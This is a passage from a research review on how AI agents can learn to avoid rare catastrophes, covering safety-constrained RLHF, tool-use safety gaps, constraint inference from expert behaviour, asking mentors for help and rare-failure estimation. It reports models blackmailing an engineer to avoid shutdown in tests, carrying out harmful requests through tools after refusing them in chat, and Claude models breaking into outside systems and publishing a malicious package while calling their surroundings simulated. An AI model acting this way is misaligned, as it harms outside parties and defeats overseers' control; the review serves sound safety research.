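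Σ γᵗ × β × ln(π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s))

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy being trained takes the recorded action, and π_ref is the same probability under a reference policy. The factor γ discounts later steps, and β scales the score. Training makes the actions in safe segments more likely and those in unsafe segments less likely. A Lagrange multiplier balances this safety objective against the comparisons, much as in Safe RLHF.

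In simulated control tasks with synthetic and real human feedback, PRESA did better than the leading alternatives, including methods given the true rewards and costs. This suggests that a safety limit doesn't always require an explicit cost model. But learning the limit this way still requires unsafe segments to label, and a collection of careful deliveries would contain none.

### A safety test before release

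Even if a policy meets its limit during training, the estimate of its average cost may be too low by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a final test to deal with this. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model under a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a margin to the average cost. It then scores answers to questions held back from training and calculates an upper bound on the average cost,

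upper bound = sample average + t × (standard deviation / √m)

where m is the number of test answers and t depends on how much certainty the user wants. The method returns the model only if the bound is no higher than the limit. Otherwise it reports that it has found no solution.

Suppose the limit is zero, the test answers have an average cost of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 4, and the user accepts a 10% chance of error. With 400 answers the bound is about −0.24, and the model passes. With 25 answers it is about 0.55, and the model fails although its average is the same.

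The method is guaranteed to return a model whose average cost exceeds the limit no more than 10% of the time. In 30 trials with a small model, it never did. This is consistent with the guarantee, but the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9.5%, at 95% confidence.

This guarantee offers limited protection against rare disasters because it applies to the average across answers, so a model can pass despite giving an occasional catastrophic answer. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, a test of 4,000 answers will miss the problem about two times in three. The calculation also assumes that sample averages follow a bell curve, which is least accurate when a few extreme cases dominate. Chittepu and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids this assumption when harm scores have a known range. They also say that the guarantee holds only if users ask the same kinds of questions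 after release as those in the test.

The costs in the test are predictions, so a danger that the cost model fails to detect will not raise the bound. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model on comparisons alone, without the labels that fix the zero point in Safe RLHF. Adding 5 to every cost would fit those comparisons equally well, but it could turn a pass into a failure. The statistical guarantee is sound under its assumptions, but it is unclear what level of harm a limit of zero represents.

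### Written harm and real tools

For a language model, the unsafe examples are mostly text rather than actions the model has taken. When a crowdworker approves a refusal to help someone falsify a school grade, the label applies to the text of the refusal. A model with access to the school's records can change the grade through a tool call, a structured command that runs an outside program, without writing anything that a label covers.

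In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in chat also avoid carrying them out with tools. They wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law, each with one version for ordinary chat and two for a model with tools. Fixed rules checked every tool call for forbidden actions, such as bypassing a required approval. The five models refused between 44% and 76% of the requests in chat. Under normal prompting, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call when it had tools.

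Command R 7B had the lowest figure, but it called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. The highest figure may overstate the effect of tools alone, because the versions with tools were also worded differently to mention them explicitly. Instructions that stressed safety helped some models much more than others, cutting the rate from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

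Gupta and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five models when tools were available. Restoring it to its level in chat prevented between 13% and 90% of the unsafe tool calls, depending on the model. In most of the prevented cases, the model made no call at all instead of a safer one, so restoring the pattern rarely led to a safe way of doing the task.

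Larger models also show the gap. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found it in six frontier models, with 219 cases even when the instructions stressed safety. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) reports that a language model that refuses a request in chat does not always refuse it when controlling a robot, although the study used small samples and one wording per task.

Such comparisons test finished models, so they cannot isolate the effect of written training examples. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) comes closer by training models to refuse in text, with no tool calls in the training data, and then testing their decisions to use a tool. Three combinations of model and training recipe showed evidence that the refusals carried over to these decisions without harming legitimate tool use. Other runs were inconclusive. Each combination had only one training run, so some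 of the variation may be due to chance.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that written scenarios can transfer. Earlier tests had placed AI agents in fictional dilemmas where some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, trained a model on written examples in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas but took no action itself. Training on 3 million tokens (word fragments) of this advice improved its behaviour in the agent tests as much as training on data that closely resembled the tests did.

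Training seems to work better when examples of the right action include the reasons for it. According to a summary by the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), training on correct responses to similar dilemmas reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%. When researchers rewrote the same responses to include reasoning about values, the rate fell to 3%. This is encouraging for teaching models about disasters that have never happened, but the tests were also fictional, so they show only that the training carries over from one kind of invented situation to another.

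Developers can also train on tool use directly. *AgentAlign* (2025) turns common patterns of harmful activity into instructions for simulated tools and pairs them with refusals. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to plan, check its plan for danger, and then act or refuse. The training compares whole sequences of actions, because a single score often doesn't reflect differences in safety. It reduced harmful behaviour by up to 50% without reducing performance on harmless tasks.

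Other results suggest that this balance is hard to achieve. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety training for tool use largely survived later training for helpfulness, but safer models were consistently less helpful. Training on both goals at once changed the balance between them without removing the trade-off, even though the data contained responses that were both safe and helpful.

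### Real systems mistaken for a simulation

Simulated tools let a model practise taking actions rather than describing them, but the model may also learn that its surroundings are usually fake. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents during security exercises in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

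In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident, in isolation, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its steps.

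The researchers then replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one point in the incident, these signs raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. Only a line stating outright that it had reached the public internet stopped the model from publishing the package by its original route. The mistaken belief therefore cannot fully explain the behaviour, because the model often carried on after writing that the target might be real.

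Not every case involved a model that thought its surroundings were simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added a notice forbidding access, the model mostly held back. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 also never described its surroundings as simulated, but it treated other people's machines as part of the exercise.

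These incidents show a weakness of teaching an agent with invented dangers. ReQueST's reward model gives a picture of a fall the same score whether the fall is real or imagined. A language model, however, can learn that an action is acceptable because nothing is at stake, and then wrongly apply that exception when the stakes are real. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, Anthropic found the model justifying reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that a website was simulated, which it was in those episodes. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure.

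That is a hypothesis, and the investigation found no definitive cause. This kind of justification became less common as Mythos 5's training went on, so training does not appear to have consistently rewarded it. The incidents also do not show that training on hypothetical dangers causes such behaviour. Some evidence suggests the opposite, because it helped to train on other artificial exercises, in which Anthropic made a task impossible and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get round the obstacle. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where higher is worse, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic had left an early set of these exercises out of the released model's training and now considers that a mistake.

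Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise to test newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The two newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. This time they were right, so the test cannot show how they would behave if real systems were at stake. Connecting them to real systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent.

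## Inferring limits from safe behaviour, and asking for help

The methods so far need people to label something as dangerous, such as a proposed action, an invented clip or a written request. An agent can also learn to avoid danger without such labels, by inferring hidden limits from what careful people choose not to do or by asking for help in unfamiliar situations.

### What careful experts give up

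We can learn little about unvisited places from safe recordings unless we know what the demonstrator wanted. Suppose the delivery robot's operators want fast deliveries but always use the lift, which takes four minutes, even though the stairs would take one. They accept this delay every time, so there is probably something wrong with the stairs.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, turn this reasoning into a method called Counterfactual KKT. They assume that the system knows the task's reward and that the expert earns as much as possible without breaking a hidden limit. The method has four steps:

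1. A network learns from the expert's recordings to predict what each action leads to.
2. The system picks a point in a recording, makes 64 random variations of the expert's next 24 actions, and predicts where each would lead.
3. It keeps the variations that would have earned more than the expert's own actions.
4. A second network, the constraint model, learns to give positive scores to the kept variations and scores of zero or less to the recordings.

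Nobody carries out the variations, so the system gets examples of forbidden behaviour without anyone breaking the limit.

Suppose a robot has to reach a door 10 metres away across a lobby, and it loses 1 point per metre. The expert's path curves round an empty patch of floor and is 12 metres long. The system compares three ways to drive the first 6 metres:

| First 6 metres | Metres left to the door | Total reward | Earns more than the expert |
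|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's curve | 6 | −12 | – |
| Straight across the patch | 4 | −10 | yes |
| A wider curve | 8 | −14 | no |

The straight path would have earned 2 points more, so the constraint model learns that something along it is forbidden. The expert also avoided the wider curve, but had a reason to do so anyway, so that choice is not evidence of a limit. The system has to estimate the remaining distance because it would otherwise score all three paths −6.

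The reasoning is valid if the expert's path is the best one that stays within the limit, because any path that earns more reward must break it. Zhang and colleagues prove this assuming the predictions are exact. In their tests on simulated robots, where learned networks made the predictions, between 92% and 100% of the kept variations broke the limit at some point.

KKT stands for the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which describe the best choice under a limit. Let r be the reward and c the constraint score, which is positive when the limit is broken. For a single decision, the conditions are

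slope of r = λ × slope of c, with λ ≥ 0, c ≤ 0 and λ × c = 0

Here λ measures how strongly the limit constrains the expert. Where the expert's path runs along the edge of the patch, moving slightly inwards would shorten the path, so the limit must be active and λ is positive. λ is zero wherever the limit makes no difference. The method trains the constraint model to fit a version of these conditions on the recordings, which helps it place the boundary.

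Neither source of information was enough alone. In one task, 77% of the steps in a test set respected the true limit. A constraint model that learned only from the variations rejected every step, and one that learned only from the KKT conditions accepted 99%. One that learned from both accepted 68%.

### How far the inference can be trusted

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with ICSDICE, which also learns limits from fixed recordings but needs some recordings that may break those limits. Both methods learned from about 50,000 steps of expert behaviour, and ICSDICE also used 200,000 steps of worse behaviour. The table shows the average number of steps that broke the limit in a 1,000-step test.

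| Simulated robot | What the limit concerns | ICSDICE | Counterfactual KKT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 96.8% |
| Four-legged | Speed of the joints | 82.3 | 15.3 | 81.4% |
| Hopping | Angle of the foot | 110.6 | 17.6 | 84.1% |
| Running | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 34.6% |
| Walking | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 56.3% |

These are large improvements, but even the best result would be unacceptable if each violation were a catastrophe. Only the constraint model learned from safe recordings alone. To match the tests of the rival methods, the researchers then trained the agents on data that included the worse behaviour, after removing the steps that the constraint model rejected. An operator who has only safe recordings could not train agents this way.

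The inference also depends on the expert being near-optimal. If the expert curves round the patch out of habit, the method will infer a limit that doesn't exist. A simpler experiment, in which the researchers told the system what kind of limit to look for and it had to find only one number, shows how this can happen. The true value was −3.0 for two of the robots. The system found −2.98 for one and −2.05 for the other, whose expert's behaviour fitted the KKT conditions less well. That error would only make the robot too cautious. A careless expert would cause a worse error, because the method treats everything in the recordings as permitted. The experts in these tests were programs, so the results don't show how well the method would work with human experts, who are ordinarily sloppier.

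The assumption of a known reward is harder to meet. Many systems learn from human judgements because nobody can write the reward down. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a network that had learned to predict it, violations rose to 89 for the robot with limited joint speeds and 134 for the running robot, both worse than ICSDICE's results. The KKT conditions use the slope of the reward, and a network can predict the reward well but get its slope wrong. Also training the network to match the slope reduced the violations to 67 and 51, but this requires the true reward function that the network was meant to replace.

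Experts' behaviour also doesn't reveal a limit when they would gain nothing by breaking it. If the patch of floor isn't on the way to anywhere, careful and careless experts will both stay off it. A robot with the same goal has no reason to cross it either, but a new destination could give it one. The variations start from recorded situations and last only 24 steps, so they won't reach a staircase at the end of a corridor that nobody has recorded.

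*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) treats any state unlike the demonstrated ones as suspect, whether or not entering it would bring more reward. A network estimates how likely a state is to belong with the demonstrated ones. The agent receives the task's reward in familiar states and a penalty in unfamiliar ones. This can cover dangers that offer no extra reward, but it also discourages the agent from entering harmless unfamiliar states. The agent has to practise in its environment to learn this way, and may enter unsafe states as it does.

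### Asking a mentor

An agent that can ask a person for help doesn't have to treat everything unfamiliar as bad. The person it asks, called the mentor, only has to show it a safe action, which is easier than an overseer's job of recognising and blocking dangerous ones. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that people may not recognise a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if they would never take those actions themselves.

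In Plaut and colleagues' model, the agent sees a situation x at each step and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent never observes μ, the chance that an action avoids catastrophe at that step, and learns only from the mentor's answers. The chances at each step multiply, so an agent that is 99.9% safe per step has a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe for 1,000 steps.

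Plaut and colleagues call the agent's extra risk its regret,

R = (product of μ for the mentor's actions) − (product of μ for the agent's actions)

If the mentor would get through the task with 99% probability and the agent with 95%, the regret is 0.04. The aim is for the expected regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows, while the agent asks for help on a smaller and smaller share of steps. Risk can only build up during a task, but the expected regret can still be lower for longer tasks because T is the length planned in advance, and an agent with a longer task ahead uses stricter settings from the start.

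### When asking can work

To ask less often, the agent must apply advice about one situation to another. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalisation. If m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, then for any other situation x′,

difference between μ(x, m(x)) and μ(x, m(x′)) ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

Advice about a similar situation is nearly as safe to use as advice about the present one. If L is 0.02 and the two situations are 0.5 apart, using it adds a risk of at most 1%.

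This approach depends heavily on how the agent measures distance. In a 2025 paper that extends the model, Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumped above 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would mislead the agent, and a better measure would place the two spots far apart.

Local generalisation is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that for any agent that asks on a vanishing share of steps,

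worst-case expected regret → 1 as T → ∞

A regret of 1 means the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is certain to cause it. In the proof, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is right, and knowing which one doesn't help the agent infer the right action in any other section. The wrong action is only slightly risky, so local generalisation holds.

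Suppose there are 10,000 sections, the task lasts a million steps and the agent asks 1,000 times. The agent then has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, where it never asks, and it will be wrong on about 450,000 steps. With L equal to 1, each wrong action carries an average risk of one in 40,000, so the agent has about a 0.001% chance of avoiding catastrophe.

The agent fails because the mentor's policy is too complicated to learn from so few answers. The positive theorem therefore assumes that the agent knows a sufficiently simple class of policies that includes the mentor's. One measure of simplicity is the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of situations for which the class contains every possible pattern of answers. Suppose the mentor always stops for obstacles closer than some fixed distance. No rule of this kind stops for a far obstacle but drives on towards a near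 one, so the class never contains every pattern for two situations, and its VC dimension is 1. In the impossibility proof, the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations vary somewhat randomly and don't concentrate too heavily in one place. If they can arrive in the most awkward order possible, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits how many mistakes such an order can force on the best learner. Under either condition, and leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, Plaut and colleagues' algorithm achieves

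expected regret of at most T^(−1/(2n+1)), with at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions

where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The regret shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the questions become a smaller share of the steps.

The algorithm learns the mentor's policy by asking for help at random moments and giving less weight to candidate policies that disagree with the answers. Before it acts, it looks for the most similar situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose the action it now proposes. If that situation is too different from the current one, it asks again. Learning the policy limits the number of mistakes, and the similarity check limits the risk of each one. For example, if a robot at the top of the stairs proposes to drive forward, but the mentor has recommended that only in flat corridors, the robot should ask for help.

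### When a mistake changes everything afterwards

The original model compares the agent and the mentor in the same sequence of situations. This leaves out an important kind of harm, because an agent's mistakes can lead it into worse situations than the mentor would ever face. The 2025 extension compares the two on separate runs from the same starting point, and also requires the agent to earn reward.

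Plaut and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward forever, the other leads to low reward forever, and the agent can't tell which is which. Once the agent has chosen Hell, all its later actions are equally good, so a comparison that starts from Hell shows no loss. The new comparison counts the loss at every remaining step. One answer from a mentor is enough for the agent to choose correctly.

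They prove that, under much the same assumptions, the agent's average shortfall in reward per step and its rate of asking for help both approach zero. The proof uses the fact that the agent never observes μ. Its guarantee of avoiding catastrophe therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including definitions that count it as a catastrophe to stray from where the mentor would have gone. An agent that is safe under all of these definitions must earn nearly as much as the mentor. Earlier guarantees of this kind covered only a finite number of states, but a real robot rarely encounters exactly the same state twice.

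Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of questions grows like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is how many numbers describe the situation. Ignoring constant factors, the agent would ask for help on about 3% of a million steps if n is 1, but 53% if n is 10, and a camera image contains thousands of numbers. They suggest starting from a set of recordings could greatly reduce the number of questions. The agent would still need a mentor on call and a perfect way to measure distance.

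### Assuming the worst, or delegating

Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps a set of possible models of the world, each with a probability that it updates as it learns. It selects the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%, then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case reward across those models. It tends to ask the mentor when the mentor might do much better than this plan, and it always asks when every plan has a worst-case reward of zero.

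Suppose one of the delivery robot's models matches the real world exactly, except that driving onto the stairs ends all reward forever. If the robot has never been on the stairs, it has no evidence against this model. So as long as it keeps considering the model, it will choose another action or ask for help. The corridor comparisons in the staircase problem left both rewards possible, and a pessimistic agent would act on the worse one.

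The same argument works for any event E that has never happened, provided that the agent's models are rich enough to detect it. Cohen and Hutter prove that

chance that the agent ever causes E for the first time ≤ (1 − β) / w

where w is the probability the agent initially gave to the model in which E ends all reward. If w is 0.001, keeping this chance below 1% requires β to be 0.99999. The less probable the agent finds such a model at the start, the more pessimistic it has to be. Nobody has to describe the event or know that it is dangerous, although the theorem doesn't stop the mentor from causing it. In the long run, the agent also earns at least as much as the mentor, and its chance of asking approaches zero.

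These guarantees hold only if the agent starts out giving some probability to the true world and to the mentor's true policy. This is a weak assumption if the agent considers every computable world, but then nobody could carry out the calculations. The results on reward and asking for help hold only in the limit, so we can't tell from them how long the agent will need help.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gets definite rates by assuming more. The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world and its adviser, one of which is true, and the world has finitely many states. The adviser must never enter a trap, a state that permanently reduces the reward the agent can earn, and must have at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent takes an action itself only if the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. Otherwise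 it lets the adviser decide.

In return, Kosoy's agent approaches the best possible performance, even if the adviser is mediocre. The limit on the number of delegations grows with the fourth root of how far ahead the agent plans, so planning 16 times further only doubles the limit. But the agent drops hypotheses that become too improbable, so there is a small chance it drops the true one. A short list of hypotheses that is sure to include the true one is realistic for a board game but not for an office building.

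### Dangers that look familiar

An agent won't ask about a new danger that looks like a familiar safe situation. The top of the stairs might be only 0.01 away from an ordinary corridor by the agent's measure, even though driving forward is fatal at the stairs and safe in the corridor. Local generalisation would then require L to be at least 100, which is too large for the theorem to give useful protection. Pessimism doesn't fully solve this problem either, since the stairs and the corridor may produce the same sensor readings.

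*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports evidence of this problem in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. The coin is always at the far right of the level during training, so an agent can learn to run right instead of seeking the coin (*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, 2024). Trinh and colleagues let such agents ask for help in new levels. Asking always improved performance, but agents that used their own internal state to decide when to ask did so only after making a mistake. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin at all. Running right had been enough during training, so the agent had no need to notice the coin. Similarly, a robot trained only on flat floors may never learn to notice a drop.

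Agents can miss the need for help even in familiar settings. *INSIGHT* (2025) tested robot control models and found that a detector trained with strong supervision caught 78% of the moments when the robot needed help, while one trained with weaker supervision caught 19%. A rule based on the model's own uncertainty caught 82%, but about two thirds of its requests were unnecessary.

Detection is easier when developers can collect examples of what the agent should flag as unfamiliar. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), a language model sometimes proposed impossible actions, such as picking up a table. The robot overestimated the value of some of these, so it selected them. The researchers then trained several networks and rejected actions on which the networks disagreed too much. This clearly separated out the impossible actions, but the researchers had used known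 examples of such actions to set the threshold. Developers have no such examples for a danger that nobody has thought of.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a benchmark for this harder case. The agent has no contact with the expert during training, and must then decide when to ask for help in an environment that differs from the one it trained in.

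The random questions in Plaut and colleagues' original algorithm offer some protection, because they don't depend on whether a situation looks familiar. But if the robot asks at random on 1% of steps, it has only a 1% chance of asking when it first mistakes the top of the stairs for a corridor.

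## How much of the rare danger each method reaches

Every method so far misses some dangers, so comparing the methods means measuring how much each one misses. Developers usually report a safety model's accuracy on a test set or how many labels it learned from. Neither figure measures how well the model will handle dangers that are rare or missing from the data.

### Coverage, accuracy and labels

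Coverage is the share of the dangers an agent could meet on which its learned judgement is correct. Let w(d) be the weight of danger d, and let c(d) be 1 if the safety model recognises d and 0 if it doesn't. Then

coverage = Σ w(d) × c(d) / Σ w(d)

where both sums run over all the dangers the agent could meet.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a million situations in a year, and 100 of them are dangerous: 90 glass doors, nine wet floors and one open staircase. Its safety model recognises the glass doors and classifies everything else as safe. It makes ten errors in a million, so its accuracy is 99.999%. Its coverage is 90% if every dangerous situation has equal weight, 33% if each of the three kinds of danger has equal weight, and 8% if the staircase has a thousand times the weight of any other dangerous situation. Labelling ten thousand more glass doors would not change these figures, because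 the model already recognises glass doors.

For catastrophes, it makes more sense to weight coverage by kind or by harm than by frequency, because weighting by frequency mostly measures coverage of dangers that are common enough to label anyway. A model that classifies everything as dangerous has full coverage, so reports of coverage should also include the false-alarm rate.

Reddy and colleagues came close to measuring coverage in their navigation task. They calculated the share of unsafe positions that the reward model classified as unsafe in 200 stored trajectories, which had a balance of good, neutral and unsafe steps. ReQueST scored 100%, but the task contained only one trap.

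The guarantee for Sim-OPRL depends instead on how well the recordings cover the best policy's behavior. Pace and colleagues show that their coefficient C is at most the largest ratio of how often the best policy takes a step to how often the recordings include it. If 20% of the best policy's steps are in the lift and 2% of the recorded steps are, the ratio for the lift is 10.

### What a clean test can show

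If each test episode fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. So if n episodes produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

Rahtz and colleagues ran their main agents for 1,500 episodes in each arena. Even if the agents had never failed in those episodes, their true failure rate could have been as high as 0.2%. A delivery robot with that rate would have about 20 accidents in 10,000 deliveries.

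A rare hazard may also never come up in the test. If the robot passes an open staircase once in 10,000 deliveries, the chance that 1,500 test deliveries include no staircase is 0.9999¹⁵⁰⁰, or 86%. In that case, a robot that always stops at stairs would get the same result as one that always drives down them. The company would need about 30,000 deliveries for a 95% chance of meeting at least one staircase. In the arena, a full episode took about 15 minutes, so running 30,000 one after another would take about 312 days.

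Trials that share a model are even weaker evidence. The 1,500 episodes in each arena came from three reward models, which had learned from the same curves and relied on the same simulator. The 3/n bound applies to the average failure rate of those three models. Only three trials test whether a fourth model would be safe. Even if all three models are safe, up to 63% of models trained this way could be unsafe, because the chance of drawing three safe ones would then be 0.37³, or about 5%. There is only one trial of whether the method would work with a new simulator, so the upper bound there is 95%. Running the same models for another million episodes would not improve either bound.

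### How optimisation finds the gaps

Even a large test can mislead if it samples situations at random, because an agent that maximises reward picks the plan with the highest predicted reward. In the arena, the agent chose among 128 random plans up to 18 times per episode, so it considered as many as 2,304. Suppose that one plan in 10,000 leads over the edge but gets a higher predicted reward than any safe plan. The reward model would be right on 99.99% of random plans, but the agent would choose a fatal plan whenever one was among the 128. In an episode with 18 choices, the chance of this happening is 1 − 0.9999²³⁰⁴, or 21%. A better planner would make the same reward model more dangerous. If the agent compared ten times as many plans each time, the chance would be 90%.

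The Road Runner agent found a gap in its Blocker by trial and error. In the navigation task, the reward models from earlier methods wrongly rewarded agents for continuing up and to the right after passing the goal, toward the trap. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is meant to catch such errors before an agent acts on them.

Rahtz and colleagues found that a reward model's error on held-out curves poorly predicted how well the agent would perform. One reason they give is that the clips came from random or optimised actions, so they didn't necessarily show the states the agent would visit. Another is that people drew the curves inconsistently. The researchers tried to make a careful test set by hand but gave up because it took too long.

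### Searching for failures

Developers can search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up by chance. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested simulated humanoids that had learned to stand without falling. A typical one fell once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, which is more episodes than the agent was trained on.

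The researchers instead trained a network to predict the risk of a fall from the starting position. The finished agent fell too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned from earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often. To search for a fall, the researchers drew many random starting positions, tested the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. This method found a fall after a median of 33 episodes, while random testing took about 3,100 times as many. In a driving game, it found a crash after five episodes, compared with about 1,000 for random testing.

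This kind of search can also estimate how common failures are. If it chooses a starting position ten times as often as random testing would, each failure from that position counts as a tenth of a failure. With this correction, 15,000 episodes were enough to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, compared with 510,000 for random testing.

Uesato and colleagues also tried repeating the starting positions that had caused falls during training. This was often faster than random testing. But one of the five humanoids did not fall from any of these positions and still fell from others, so an agent can fix all its known failures without becoming safe.

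The search depends on the finished agent failing in ways that resemble the failures of weaker versions, and on those versions failing often enough for the network to learn from them. These failures do no harm in a physics simulator, but for a real catastrophe they bring back the original problem of needing catastrophes to learn how to avoid them.

### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

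Rare failures are easier to study in language models, because asking a question again is safe and takes little compute. Models usually draw their answers at random, so a model that refuses a question once may give a harmful answer on the thousandth attempt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five small models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but 74% of them got at least one harmful answer when it gave 10,000 randomly drawn answers to each.

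To avoid drawing so many samples, the researchers changed the model's internal activity so that harmful answers became more common, and then corrected for the change. With k answers from the altered model, the estimated chance of harm is

(1/k) Σ h × (original model's probability of the answer / altered model's probability of the answer)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a harmful answer has a chance of 1 in 10,000 in the original model and 1 in 10 in the altered one. About 50 of 500 samples will be harmful, each counting as 0.001, which gives the correct estimate of 0.0001. In the experiments, this took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

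A company also needs to know about questions that nobody has asked yet. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate each test question's chance of producing a harmful answer, then extrapolate from the highest of these chances to larger sets of questions. Let Q(n) be the chance of a harmful answer that only one question in n exceeds. They found that −ln Q(n) tends to shrink by a constant factor each time n is multiplied by ten. Suppose Q is one in a million for n = 100 and one in 10,000 for n = 1,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of two thirds. Multiplying n by ten twice more brings it to 4.1, so the worst of 100,000 questions should have about a 1 in 60 chance of producing a harmful answer.

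The tests of this method used questions about making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When forecasting the worst of 90,000 questions from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the questions instead of only the worst ten. Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little computation but leaves out other ways of giving the same information.

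These forecasts assume that people will ask the same kinds of questions after release as in the test, but wording alone can greatly change the risk. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of their questions in 25 ways each, without trying to trick anyone. For one question, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. Estimates from 30% of the reworded questions predicted the worst risk among the rest quite well. But the researchers divided the questions at random, so versions of the same question could appear in both groups, and this result doesn't show that the forecast would hold for a new kind of request.

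For even rarer events, the choice of method depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the probability is worse. For a catastrophe, underestimating is normally worse. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) estimated how often random text would make a tiny language model produce one particular token. The true probabilities ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Methods that searched for text that would produce the token often found none, so their estimate was zero. Parulekar and Liu's own method splits the event into stages and multiplies their probabilities. For example, nine stages with a one-in-ten chance each give one in a billion. This method was usually more accurate than the best earlier one when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted as much worse, the earlier method could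 be more accurate because it tended to overestimate.

All these methods need some way to recognise a failure, such as a sensor for falls or a model that judges answers. Jones and colleagues also warn that a search can miss failures by looking in the wrong place, or find ones too rare to matter. So searching and forecasting can show how often an agent fails in known ways, but they can't measure how much danger the test leaves out.

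### Comparing the methods

The table rates how well each method should cover five kinds of danger. Ratings marked "experiment" are based on a test, and those marked "argument" are based on reasoning, including mathematical proofs. The ratings are rough judgements because the experiments used different tasks and measures.

| Kind of danger | Blocking | Invented trajectories | Inference from safe behaviour | Asking for help |
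|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible approach, such as a cliff edge | High for simple boundaries: the Pong Blocker stopped every attempt (experiment) | High: agents were about as safe when the simulator had learned from no falls (experiment) | Partial: simulated robots still broke limits on 3 to 74 steps in 1,000 (experiment) | High if the agent's measure of distance registers the edge in time (argument) |
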